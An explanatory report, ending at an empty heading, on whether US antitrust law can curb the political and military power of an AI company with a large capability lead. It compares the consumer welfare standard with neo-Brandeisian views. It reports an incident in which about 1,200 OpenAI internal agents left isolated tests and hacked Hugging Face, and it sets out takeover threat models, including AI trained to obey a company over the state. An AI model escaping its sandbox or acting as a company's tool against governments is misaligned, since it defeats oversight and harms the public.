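# Can competition law check the political and military power an AI lead may bring?

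## What is the worry, and what does competition law normally do?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, is the law against cartels, monopolization and anticompetitive mergers. Enforcers use it to keep markets competitive, and they mostly gather evidence about prices, output, product quality and what happened to rival sellers. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and some researchers worry that one of them could gain power that would not show up in this evidence. A company far enough ahead might sway officials, break into a state's computers or design weapons while charging its customers ordinary prices. Competition law comes up here because it is one of the few bodies of law under which a government can already break up a private company.

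### From a lead of months to a lead over governments

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sets out the worry in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). AI systems can now find weaknesses in a huge range of important software, so developers have to use AI to find and patch those weaknesses in time. She expects that defending against AI-driven fraud, propaganda and drone attacks will also require AI. While several companies sell systems of similar quality, a government can choose which one to use for defence. Governments still had that choice in June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years, and Cotra called ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable".

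That closeness might not last once AI research itself is automated. In another post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines "AI research parity" as the first point at which removing the AI systems from AI research would slow it more than removing all the humans. People would probably still be better at many subtasks, but their labour as a whole would matter less than the AI systems' work. She guessed that it would take a couple of years until AI could do any AI research unaided, and another couple to reach parity. The field would then have, in effect, millions of researchers, compared with thousands today.

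A company that starts three months behind a rival may stay three months behind as AI progress speeds up, but those three months will contain far more progress. On one set of assumptions in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. If the pace then held at ten times today's, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the present rate, which is about the time between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

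From there Cotra sees two ways for the leader to gain power over a state. First, police forces and the military could come to rely wholly on the company because only its own AI is good enough to stop its AI. If the company had trained the system to put the company's values, or its chief executive's orders, ahead of the ordinary chain of command, Cotra says the result would be like having foreign double agents run the US government. Second, the company could keep its best system in-house, use it to develop weapons, and end up with arms that threaten the US military.

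Not all AI researchers see the concentration of power as a leading concern. It came up in six transcripts from the interviews with 25 participants for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen participants raised the fear that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

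### How much of this is speculation

The first steps of the argument describe what has already happened. AI does a large share of the engineering inside the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, though this is the company's own figure and code is only part of research. The next step, in which automated research produces better AI that speeds up research further, and progress accelerates rapidly, is a forecast.

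Whether it takes off depends largely on what economists call the returns to research effort, r. Better AI supplies more research labour, but each further advance also takes more labour to find. If r is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress fades after automation. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who looked at the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The tenfold figure assumes that r stays that high and that nothing else slows progress, but several things might. Research needs computing power for experiments, and if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software advances alone could not set off the explosion.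 Training runs can also take three months or more. And some tasks may resist automation, in which case, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models it, doing the automated tasks more efficiently helps less and less, because the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

Nobody has good measurements of most of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work an empirical estimate of its condition for self-sustaining acceleration in a model with economic feedback. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the point at which frictions begin to slow automated research as "unknown". Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describe their evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the level that an explosion requires.

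The weapons step is shakier still, because it assumes that a lead in software turns quickly into a lead in physical technology. In a separate Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra writes that a six-month lead probably would let one country impose its will on the rest if it translated into a centuries-long lead in weapons, and that people disagree enormously about whether it would. On a slower view, the feedback loop needs factories, robots and chip plants, so outsiders would see it coming. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes a complaint by two researchers, JS Denain and Anson Ho, that predictions of this kind often rest on AI capability alone and leave out how hard the technology is to build. The complaint mostly doesn't apply to cyber weapons, because they are made entirely of software.

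There is also a decent case that leads will stay small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for about a year, but the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year...*, first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It estimates a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the military stakes are most obvious. Many companies are also competing near the top. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI,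 the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.AI, and Google.

This record is weaker evidence against Cotra than it looks. She already assumes that leads will be short in calendar time. A four-month lead is small at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, it would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The indices also cover models that companies let outsiders test, whereas companies would first use the systems that drive automated research internally. Chan and colleagues warn that a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders being able to see it. The better reply to Cotra is that the loop may fizzle, or that know-how may leak to rivals faster than the leader can pull away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* models the second possibility formally. In its model, closed laboratories keep most of their gains inside, and exchange between laboratories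 spreads them. But its key parameters are chosen to span different regimes and are not directly estimated, so the model can show what the outcome depends on but not which outcome to expect.

The state might instead take over AI companies first. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalization much more likely than a company overpowering the government, and found it worrying for different reasons.

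### Market, political and military power

Market power is the ability to profit by charging more, or offering less, than competition would allow. Political power is the ability to shape or override what governments and voters decide. Military power is the ability to coerce by force, including cyber force, or to withhold the means of force from a state. The three often occur together, since money can pay for lobbying and arms makers have few competitors, but they don't always. For example, the only cement works in a remote region has market power but no military power.

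In Cotra's second route, the reverse case, a company keeps its best system in-house and competes for customers with its second-best one. If rivals sell something comparable, the company loses sales when it raises prices, so it has little or no market power. But its in-house system works just as well regardless, and can look for holes in a ministry's network or help staff work out what would persuade a particular senator. Chan and colleagues mention this last danger, the "targeted persuasion of key decision-makers" by actors with privileged or secret access to frontier systems.

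Two events in 2026 illustrate this separation. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. Epoch AI counted around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities disclosed in June by 21 notable organizations, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before the model's release. For a while, one company decided who could use a capability of clear military interest, and it didn't need power over prices to do so. In July, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to be running isolated cybersecurity tests, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not told the agents to do this, and Chan and colleagues rightly cite the incident as a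 failure of control. It is also evidence that an AI system can attack a real target while it is still internal to a laboratory and not for sale.

### What US competition law forbids, and who enforces it

Three federal statutes matter here, and four provisions within them.

- Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) covers agreements. In the words that the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal enforcers) quotes in its guide, it outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would sweep in almost any business deal, and since 1911 the Supreme Court has confined it to unreasonable restraints. Price-fixing, bid-rigging and carving up markets among competitors are almost always illegal. For most other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against the business justification.
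- Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolization, attempts to monopolize and conspiracies to do so. A single company can violate it without agreeing anything with anyone. Having a monopoly is not by itself an offence.
- Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914) covers mergers and acquisitions. As Macmillan's *Major Antitrust Laws* paraphrases it, a company may not acquire another where the effect "may be to substantially lessen competition" or create a monopoly. The word "may" lets an enforcer act on a prediction. Since 1976 companies have had to notify the government of large deals in advance.
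- Section 5 of the FTC Act (1914) forbids "unfair methods of competition". Courts have held, according to *A Primer On Antitrust Law Fundamentals*, that this takes in everything the Sherman and Clayton Acts prohibit, along with restraints that go against the policy or spirit of those laws.

Congress left "restraint of trade" and "monopolization" undefined, so most of the detailed rules come from court decisions. It is not possible to tell from the statutory wording alone whether a given company has broken the law.

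The Department of Justice enforces the Sherman and Clayton Acts. Only it can bring criminal charges, which it brings mostly against cartels. The FTC enforces the Clayton Act and the FTC Act. It has no direct authority over the Sherman Act but reaches the same conduct through section 5 of the FTC Act. Most states also have antitrust laws, many of them modelled on the federal ones, and according to Lumen Learning, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs enforce these. Private parties can also sue under the federal statutes, except section 5, which only the FTC can enforce. Under the Clayton Act, a business or customer harmed by a violation can seek three times its losses in damages and a court order against the practice in future, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Key Antitrust Laws*.

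Courts can order more than money. They can forbid a practice, impose conditions on how a company deals with rivals, and stop a merger before it closes or undo it afterwards. They can also order a structural remedy, which changes who owns what. The Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil, then the dominant American oil company, in the same 1911 decision that confined section 1 to unreasonable restraints.

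Officials usually explain competition law by what it does for buyers. In the FTC's plain-English guide (1998), the agency's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, credited competition with "lower prices, better products, and greater consumer choice". The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Laws and You* describes the laws as prohibiting practices that unreasonably deprive consumers of the benefits of competition, resulting in higher prices. Neither account covers armies or elections, but both are introductions for the general public, and judges work from statutes and precedents.

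### The example firm

To apply these rules to specific facts, this report uses three versions of a hypothetical AI company, the example firm. Each version has a large capability lead, meaning a gap between what its best AI system can do and what its rivals' best systems can do, whether or not it sells that system.

Version A, the company in Cotra's second route, built its lead alone, by hiring well and having better research ideas. It bought no competitors and signed no contracts that shut anyone out. It has 30% of paid AI sales, and an unhappy customer can move to one of the several rivals that share the rest. Version A keeps its best model in-house, where it speeds up the company's research and could, if management wished, plan a cyberattack or a campaign to influence a legislature.

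Version B got ahead by buying rivals while they were still small and by signing exclusive deals for computing power that bar the data-centre operators involved from serving its remaining competitors. Such deals could hurt those competitors quickly because few companies control the supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an April 2026 finding that five companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Version B differs from Version A in how it got ahead, but it may be no more dangerous.

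Version C is the sole supplier of AI to the armed forces. They use its system for planning, intelligence analysis and network defence, and have no tested substitute. It has made no threats, but it could refuse to renew its contract, withhold an upgrade or attach conditions to how the military uses the system. The armed forces would have to accept its decision until they replaced the system. It could perhaps also charge them high prices, whatever its share of civilian sales.

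## What harms does the consumer welfare standard count?

A US judge hearing a case against any version of the example firm would most likely start from the consumer welfare standard, the view that antitrust should condemn only conduct that harms a company's trading partners through price, output, quality or innovation. Most courts and commentators support it, according to the law professor John Kirkwood, although the heads of both federal antitrust agencies rejected it during the Biden administration. The Sherman Act doesn't contain the words "consumer welfare", which entered the case law largely through Robert Bork, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge.

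### From Bork's book to the Supreme Court

Bork argued in 1966 that Congress had passed the Sherman Act to maximize consumer welfare, and that this aim overrode any conflicting aim. Douglas Ginsburg (2006), a federal judge, writes that the thesis was novel when Bork published it and had become the conventional wisdom of the federal courts by 1977. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), Bork also argued that most of the business practices then under attack saved costs and did not harm competition, with price-fixing the main exception.

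The Supreme Court used Bork's phrase the following year in *Reiter v. Sonotone Corp*. Kathleen Reiter had sued Sonotone and five other hearing-aid manufacturers on behalf of a class of buyers. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, she claimed that the manufacturers had fixed prices and that the buyers had overpaid, and the manufacturers replied that she had no standing to sue. The Court sided with Reiter. Chief Justice Warren Burger cited Bork in the opinion and wrote that Congress designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription".

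Daniel Crane says in *The Tempting of Antitrust* that the Court relied mainly on Bork's argument about what Congress intended. The Sling, an antitrust commentary site, argues that the rest of Burger's paragraph leaves his meaning uncertain. That doubt seems fair, because the Court had to decide whether shoppers could recover an overcharge, and it could do so without settling whose gains count as consumer welfare or whether antitrust has other aims.

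Petit and Radic (2024), in *The Superiority of the Consumer Welfare Standard*, think the usual account gives Bork too much credit for the standard. They find traces of it in seventeenth-century common law and early Supreme Court cases, and think American courts could plausibly have reached it without him.

### Buyers' gains or total gains

In *Economics or Populism?*, Erik Hovenkamp (2026) defines a buyer's surplus as the most she would pay for a product minus the price she pays. Someone who values a glass of wine at $15 and buys it for $10 has a surplus of $5. Consumer welfare is the sum of these surpluses across everyone in the market, and people who don't buy count as zero.

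Suppose the example firm sells an AI subscription for $10 a month and has 100 subscribers. It cuts the price to $6, and subscriptions rise to 160. The original 100 subscribers save $4 each, or $400 together. Each of the 60 new subscribers gains the difference between $6 and the most they would have paid. If demand is linear, with each dollar off the price bringing in 15 more subscribers, these gains are spread evenly from almost $4 down to almost nothing. They average $2, which adds $120. Buyers as a group are $520 a month better off.

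Herbert Hovenkamp (2019), in *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?*, points out that Bork's "consumer welfare" included producers' profits, and that Bork called it "merely another term for the wealth of the nation". Economists call the sum of buyers' gains and producers' profits total surplus. If each subscription costs the firm $4 to supply, the price cut lowers its profit from $600 to $320. Buyers gain $520 and the firm loses $280, so total surplus rises by $240.

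The price cut increases both sums, but a merger that raises prices and also cuts costs can increase one sum and reduce the other. Suppose the firm charges $6, then buys a rival and raises the price back to $10. The merger also cuts the cost of supplying a subscription from $4 to $1.

| Change in dollars per month | Price cut from $10 to $6 | Merger that raises the price from $6 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
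| Buyers' surplus | +520 | −520 |
| Firm's profit | −280 | +580 |
| Total surplus | +240 | +60 |

The merger is lawful under Bork's test because total welfare has gone up, but it is unlawful under the test most people now mean by "consumer welfare", because buyers have lost $520 and the firm's gain can't offset their loss.

In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson made the case for total surplus look strong by calculating that, on typical assumptions, a 4% saving in costs could make up for a 20% increase in price. Herbert Hovenkamp objects that Williamson assumed perfect competition before the merger, with prices no higher than costs, and that the mergers enforcers challenge rarely happen in such markets. In the subscription example, dropping that assumption doubles the saving needed to keep total surplus unchanged. If each subscription had cost $6 to supply before the merger, a saving of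 $1.20 on each would have been enough. With a starting cost of $4, the firm also loses $2 of profit on each of the 60 lost sales, so the saving has to be $2.40.

Buyers' surplus is also much easier for a court to use, because the judge only has to decide whether prices will rise or output will fall. Measuring total surplus would also require the size of the cost savings and the shape of the demand curve. Herbert Hovenkamp knows of no American court that has based a judgment on that calculation, and he doubts that the choice of test has decided many cases. He thinks Bork influenced the law more by urging courts to assume that mergers and other practices saved costs, and to be sceptical of evidence of harm.

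### When an AI lead counts as a loss of quality or innovation

The modern standard covers more than prices. American Affairs' *Antitrust in the Digital Age* quotes the federal appeals court in the AT&T–Time Warner case, which held that harm to competition includes "decreased product quality and reduced innovation". The surplus sum can account for both without any change. A worse product lowers what buyers would pay. If the example firm's subscription stays at $6 but gets worse by an amount worth $2 to every potential buyer, 30 people cancel and buyers lose $290 in total, the same as if the price had risen to $8.

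Version B, which bought up small rivals and tied up computing power with exclusive deals, could do this kind of damage. Its remaining competitors would have less computing power for training and experiments, so their models would improve more slowly. Version B would then have less reason to improve its own models quickly. Customers might keep paying $6 and still end up with a worse product than they would otherwise have had. An enforcer could count that loss, along with the loss of whatever the acquired companies would have built.

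This harm would be harder to prove because the comparison is with a product that nobody made. According to American Affairs, courts too often treat price differences as the main sign of harm because other losses are difficult to quantify. AI cases may be a little easier, since outsiders regularly test new models. If a rival's releases had trailed Version B's by four months, and then by a year after the rival lost access to computing power, an enforcer would at least have some evidence to show a judge.

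An agreement between AI companies to slow down their research would also count as a harm. Erik Hovenkamp calls an agreement among competitors to cut research and development "transparently anticompetitive", even if prices and output stay the same for now. Companies might make such an agreement for safety reasons, but US courts generally reject public-interest defences for restraining competition.

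The standard also covers harm to the people and businesses that sell to a company, including its employees. When Google, Apple, Intel and other technology companies agreed not to recruit one another's engineers, the Justice Department challenged the agreements as a restraint on competition for labour. A similar agreement among AI companies would harm researchers by holding down their pay. Jonathan Kanter nonetheless said in *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks* that the standard has a "blind spot" to workers and farmers. That's wrong as a description of the theory, but closer to the truth about practice. Herbert Hovenkamp concedes that only a small share of cases focus on harm to suppliers.

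### Power that never enters the sum

Now suppose the company cutting its price from $10 to $6 is Version A, which keeps its best model in-house. It can afford the cut because the model has made its engineers more productive. Buyers gain $520. Over the same month, Version A also uses the model to prepare a cyberattack and a campaign to influence the Senate. The calculated gain is still $520, because the calculation includes only prices, numbers of subscriptions and the amounts people would pay for a subscription, and the in-house model has no price and no subscribers. The model affects the result only through the products Version A sells, where so far it has made buyers better off.

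Customers may lose by not having the best model, but the standard doesn't require companies to do all they can for buyers. Erik Hovenkamp describes it as a diagnostic tool that helps a court decide whether a practice that already restrains competition is harmful. A company that raises its own price makes its customers worse off, but he notes that nobody thinks this should be an antitrust violation. Keeping a model in-house is similar, because Version A's rivals can still train and sell whatever they like.

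Version C is slightly different because the company's customer is the armed forces. The standard counts their surplus, so an enforcer could treat an excessive price or a degraded product as a loss to them. But suppose the company in Version C charges a fair price and coerces the government by telling the defence minister that it will renew the contract only if the government drops a bill the company dislikes. If the minister gives in, the armed forces keep the system at the same price and their surplus doesn't change. The public loses a law that its representatives wanted, but the standard doesn't count that loss because the law wasn't bought or sold in a market.

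### Why defenders leave political power out

Erik Hovenkamp calls the consumer welfare standard "narrow by design". He imagines an eccentric billionaire who uses his fortune to interfere in politics. Hovenkamp accepts that society might benefit if antitrust broke up the billionaire's companies, but he would not count that benefit under the standard. He thinks protecting democracy matters far more than protecting competition, but that it should be done through laws on political activity.

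One argument for a single economic goal is that companies can plan around it. *The Goals of Antitrust* (2021) credits the exclusion of social and political goals with making the law more coherent and predictable. Today, Version A's lawyers can tell it that hiring better researchers is legal however far ahead it gets. If courts could also condemn a lead for being politically dangerous, its lawyers could hardly say when the lead became illegal. But the current standard is not very predictable either. Petit and Radic list the uncertainty of judging ambiguous conduct on difficult economic evidence as one of its drawbacks. Kanter complained that a business shouldn't need months of complex modelling to find out whether its merger is lawful.

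Defenders of the standard also worry about how officials would use a political goal. Erik Hovenkamp calls such a goal a "blank check", because nobody can say how many breakups democracy requires. Satya Marar (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law*, warns that goals such as labour rights and environmental protection would politicize enforcement. This worry is stronger for AI than for most industries. An administration that could break up an AI company for having too much political power could use the threat to make the company serve the administration. The economic standard makes such a threat harder to use, since the government has to show a judge some harm to buyers or suppliers. The standard still leaves some room for judgment, and Herbert Hovenkamp, who supports it, says bias can enter through the choice of a welfare test or the way a court applies it.

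Economic and political harms also lack a common measure. A judge can weigh a $520 gain to some buyers against a $300 loss to others, but it's much less clear how she should weigh $520 against a small increase in the chance that a company will one day be able to coerce a legislature. Herbert Hovenkamp and the economist Carl Shapiro have made this argument about mergers. According to Sandeep Vaheesan, a critic of the standard, they say economists would have to balance economic and political effects that are often impossible to quantify or compare. He replies that they assume courts would go on weighing effects case by case. Congress could instead weigh them once, when it writes a rule, and leave judges to apply it. The argument is therefore an objection to asking judges to balance political effects against prices, but not to a fixed legal limit that reflects a political judgment.

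In *Antitrust in a time of populism*, Shapiro (2018) favours tighter merger control and close scrutiny of the largest technology companies. But he warns, in a passage quoted in the Disruptive Competition Project's *An Overview of Carl Shapiro’s Paper*, that antitrust's role in promoting competition "could well be undermined" by demands that it solve other problems. Much of the pressure for tougher antitrust is consistent with his position. *Antitrust Populism and the Consumer Welfare Standard* (2020) distinguishes proposals for stronger intervention to achieve lower prices, better quality and more innovation from proposals with other aims. Neo-Brandeisian critics, who want antitrust to check private power as such, make both kinds of proposal.

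The remaining argument is that other laws can address these harms better. Erik Hovenkamp compares political antitrust to banning every car that can go faster than 25 miles an hour in order to stop speeding near a school. He would regulate lobbying and campaign contributions directly. He admits that the Supreme Court has limited such laws, notably in *Citizens United*, but thinks antitrust measures with the same purpose would face the same constitutional objections. Marar likewise says that some AI concerns, including national security, are best handled under their own statutes.

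This works well for the billionaire and less well for the example firm. Rules on lobbying and donations cover the usual ways companies influence politics, but Version A could launch a cyberattack and Version C could withhold supply. Criminal law forbids the cyberattack, but a prosecutor can normally act only once someone has attempted or planned it, and by then the company may be strong enough to resist. Procurement rules could require the armed forces to keep a second supplier, if a second company is good enough. The defenders are right that antitrust is not the obvious tool for these problems, but they haven't shown that a better one is already in place.

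### Does competition disperse political power as a by-product?

A defender of the consumer welfare standard could answer that leaving out political harm matters less than it seems. If antitrust law keeps markets competitive for the sake of buyers, no company becomes big enough to dominate a government, so the public is protected from that harm without judges having to measure it.

This is plausible for Version B. An enforcer who blocked its acquisitions and broke its exclusive deals to protect customers would also leave more companies with models near the frontier, which would give a government a choice of suppliers for its own defence. There is no such by-product for Version A, because there is no acquisition or exclusive deal to stop. Its market is already competitive by the usual measures, and its in-house lead grows regardless. Version C could go either way, depending on whether it became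 the sole supplier by shutting others out or by being the only company whose system worked.

A merger can also benefit buyers while concentrating power. Suppose two of four leading AI companies want to merge, and they can prove that pooling their computing power would give customers a better model at a lower price. The consumer welfare standard would support the merger, even though it would leave three companies with frontier systems instead of four. Such cases are probably uncommon, since merging companies rarely prove savings large enough to reverse a predicted price rise. But when they do, the standard gives an enforcer no reason to prefer four companies to three.

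Erik Hovenkamp himself doubts that smaller companies would mean less political influence. Antitrust law lets competitors lobby together, and they do. The National Association of Realtors was the second-biggest lobbyist in the United States between 1999 and 2017, although estate agency is a very unconcentrated business. This weakens the argument that antitrust reduces political power as a by-product, but the evidence concerns lobbying. Small companies can lobby by pooling money and members, but pooling these won't produce an AI system that none of them knows how to build. If the danger is that one company alone can attack or defend a state's networks, then the danger depends on how many others have a comparable system. Antitrust enforcement under this standard can raise that number only when the leader got ahead, or stays ahead, by restraining competition.

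## What harms does the neo-Brandeisian view count?

Neo-Brandeisians think antitrust should protect competitive market structures and check private power, including political power. They want antitrust to disperse power on purpose, while defenders of the consumer welfare standard can hope that competitive markets will also keep it dispersed. They take their name from Louis Brandeis, who attacked the big trusts as a lawyer and sat on the Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939. The best known neo-Brandeisians today are Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, and Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who advised Biden on competition.

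### Private power as a harm in itself

Brandeis feared that large companies could come to control the government. In a 1933 dissent, he wrote that private corporations are "sometimes able to dominate the state" (quoted by FTC commissioner Mark Meador in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative*, 2025). Brandeis also cared about what it is like to live under such companies, and Wu takes this up in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), a short history of antitrust for general readers. Khan (2020), reviewing the book in *The End of Antitrust History Revisited*, says Wu thinks that most people's sense of autonomy depends more on private companies and the structure of the economy than on government, and that real freedom includes freedom from private coercion.

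Brandeis wrote in 1914 that the Sherman Act did not prohibit "mere size" and that a business could grow as large as it was able to. But he thought size could "become noxious" because of how a company had gained it or what the company did with it. By that test, Version B is suspect because of its acquisitions and exclusive deals. In Version A, Brandeis could object only to what the company did with its in-house model.

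Pitofsky (1979), a law professor who later chaired the FTC, gives the most careful list of political harms in *The Political Content of Antitrust*. He thought judges should put economic concerns first but give some weight to political ones. He feared that concentrated economic power would create antidemocratic pressures, and he disliked leaving decisions that affect everyone to a few executives. If several big oil companies bought several big coal companies, for example, they would have a lot of control over whether the country developed alternative sources of energy. He thought this should count against the purchases even if they saved some costs and the companies would never have competed with one another.

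Pitofsky also predicted that if a few companies came to dominate most major markets, the government would take direct control of them, and he wanted antitrust to prevent that. Nationalization of a leading AI company, which some people expect and others might welcome as a solution, would be a harm in his view.

Zephyr Teachout and Khan went further in a 2014 taxonomy of corporate power. They argued that large companies already set policy, regulate markets and tax, which people normally associate with government. They added "dominance" as a catch-all for other political effects. In this sense, an online marketplace regulates its sellers when it writes rules for them and taxes them when it takes a cut of every sale. Version C would be setting policy if it made the defence minister drop a bill, whatever it charged for its system.

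### What they would examine instead of prices

*Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (Khan, 2017) argued that antitrust should promote "not welfare but competitive markets", and examined Amazon's position in those markets. Amazon had grown very fast but made little profit, because it priced below cost and kept expanding. A court that looked only for higher prices would have found little wrong.

A company's position includes the structure of its market: how many competitors it has, how big they are and how easily a new one can enter. An enforcer concerned with structure can act on these facts without predicting prices. For example, a merger is presumed unlawful if it gives the combined company more than 30% of a market, a rule that dates back to a 1963 Supreme Court decision. Version A has 30% of its market, but it got there without a merger, so the presumption wouldn't apply.

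Khan also looked for bottlenecks, meaning services that other businesses can't do without, and for conflicts of interest. She described Amazon as "essential infrastructure" for other businesses, but Amazon also competes with many of the merchants who use its site and can use what it learns about them to undercut them. An AI company could do the same. Suppose Version B sells access to its model to start-ups that build legal software. It can see which of them are growing, launch its own version of their products and give itself the newest model first. Under the consumer welfare standard, an enforcer would have to show that buyers of legal software, or the start-ups as customers for the model, were worse off. Khan would see a problem even without such harm, because the start-ups depend on a company that wants to replace them.

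Wu wants courts to ask whether conduct harms the competitive process, which he calls a "protection of competition" test. In Khan's summary, this test protects a process, whereas the consumer welfare standard maximizes a value. Under Wu's test, it is fair for a rival to lose because customers prefer another product, but not because the leader cut off its computing power.

Khan illustrates the difference with the AT&T–Time Warner case. In 2018 the Justice Department failed to stop AT&T, which owned the satellite broadcaster DirecTV, from buying Time Warner, which owned HBO. The government argued in part that consumers would pay 27 cents more, though its own expert accepted that AT&T would cut DirecTV's price by $1.20 per subscriber per month. Within months of the merger, AT&T withheld HBO from Dish, a competing broadcaster, during contract negotiations, and later raised some bills by 50%. Khan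 thinks the government went wrong by arguing over small price changes instead of the power AT&T would gain.

This is good evidence that courts and economists can predict badly, but weaker evidence against the consumer welfare standard itself, which would also count the higher bills as a harm. Bills may have risen for other reasons too.

Neo-Brandeisians may be willing to regulate a dominant company instead of breaking it up. Khan's 2017 article considered making Amazon a common carrier, which has to serve all customers on fair terms, as railways traditionally did. In her review of Wu, Khan calls competition one of several ways to check private power. She suggests public-utility rules for natural monopolies, where one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. If only one company could afford to train the best AI systems, she might therefore prefer to regulate it.

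### What Congress and the courts had in mind

Neo-Brandeisians say they are recovering the original purpose of antitrust. Their favourite evidence is a speech by Senator John Sherman, who introduced the 1890 Act. He told the Senate that a people who would not "endure a king as a political power" should not endure a king over the necessaries of life. The comparison is political, but Sherman described his "autocrat of trade" as someone who could prevent competition and "fix the price of any commodity", which is close to the modern definition of monopoly power. The speech shows that he thought economic power could be tyrannical, but not that he wanted courts to look for political power as well.

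Bork's rival claim, that Congress cared only about efficiency, has fared worse. Meador quotes Herbert Hovenkamp, who wrote in 1989 that "not a single statement" in the legislative history came close to Bork's conclusions. The legal scholar David Millon reviewed the same history and concluded that Congress worried about power. Robert Lande thinks it worried mainly about overcharges, since members of Congress called the trusts' high prices "extortion" and "robbery". If Lande is right, the debates contradict Bork's definition of consumer welfare but fit rather well with the modern one, which counts buyers' losses. Wu himself calls the search for the true original meaning an "impossible task", though Khan points out that he relies heavily on the legislative history.

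The record is stronger for the merger law of 1950, which tightened section 7 of the Clayton Act. Its sponsors, Representative Emanuel Celler and Senator Estes Kefauver, were thinking about Nazi Germany. Celler read to the House from a report that said German monopolies had "brought Hitler to power". Kefauver warned that people who lose the power to direct their economic welfare also lose the means to direct their political future. He expected that if concentration went too far, the public would take over, leading to either a fascist state or nationalized industries and then socialism. According to Pitofsky, virtually every supporter who spoke in the debates warned of political dangers.

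Pitofsky acknowledges that the House and Senate committee reports on the bill don't mention a political goal, and neither does section 7 itself. He found no record of any legislator who wanted to challenge a merger solely or mainly because it endangered democracy. He concludes that judges should consider politics when they decide how much loss of competition is too much. That seems about right. It would make merger law stricter for everyone, but it would not give an enforcer a separate charge of excessive political power.

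*Alcoa* (1945) is one of two court decisions that appear constantly in this debate. The government accused the Aluminum Company of America of monopolizing aluminium. Judge Learned Hand wrote that one could prefer a system of small producers for its "indirect social or moral effect", and that Congress had had such purposes. He thought Congress had considered great industrial consolidations "inherently undesirable", whatever their economic results. But he also accepted that a company would have a defence if it had won its position purely through superior skill, foresight and industry, a description that fits Version A very well.

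*Northern Pacific* (1958) concerned a railway that sold and leased land on condition that the occupants ship their goods on its trains. The Supreme Court called the Sherman Act a "comprehensive charter of economic liberty" and said that competition would produce low prices and high quality while helping to preserve democratic political and social institutions. Neo-Brandeisians read this as an endorsement of political aims, but a defender of the consumer welfare standard can accept all of it, because the Court presented the benefit to democracy as a by-product of competition.

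### A conservative version

Crane points out in *Antitrust's Unconventional Politics* that antitrust views don't divide neatly between left and right. Meador, for example, argues that conservatives, who already distrust big government because power corrupts, should distrust big business for the same reason. He says the risk is the same even when a company grew through its customers' free choices, because "it is the exercise of power, not its origin, that can threaten liberty". His argument goes further than *Alcoa* and would cover Version A.

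But Meador would not let a judge act on it. He agrees with Bork that weighing democracy or small business against consumers' interests is a political choice, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. He therefore wants judges to keep to the modern consumer welfare standard but apply it more strictly. He thinks Congress was more worried about letting a harmful merger through than about blocking a harmless one. He would also count a merger's savings only if they are measurable, could not be achieved without the merger, occur in the same market as the harm and go mostly to consumers.

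Meador's diagnosis is close to Khan's, but his courtroom test is a tougher version of Herbert Hovenkamp's. That test wouldn't cover Version C's threat to the defence minister. Meador would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it, and he thinks Congress is free to balance political interests however it likes.

He also accuses today's neo-Brandeisians of following William O. Douglas, Brandeis's successor on the Supreme Court, rather than Brandeis himself. Brandeis looked at companies' methods and intentions and, in Meador's view, never wanted courts to decentralize the economy, as Douglas did. Dissenting in a 1948 steel case, Douglas wrote that industrial power "should be scattered into many hands", and that it was irrelevant whether the men who held it were respectable and social-minded. Of all these writers, Douglas is most clearly opposed to a company like Version A, which has done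 nothing wrong yet.

### Clear rules, political abuse and costs to buyers

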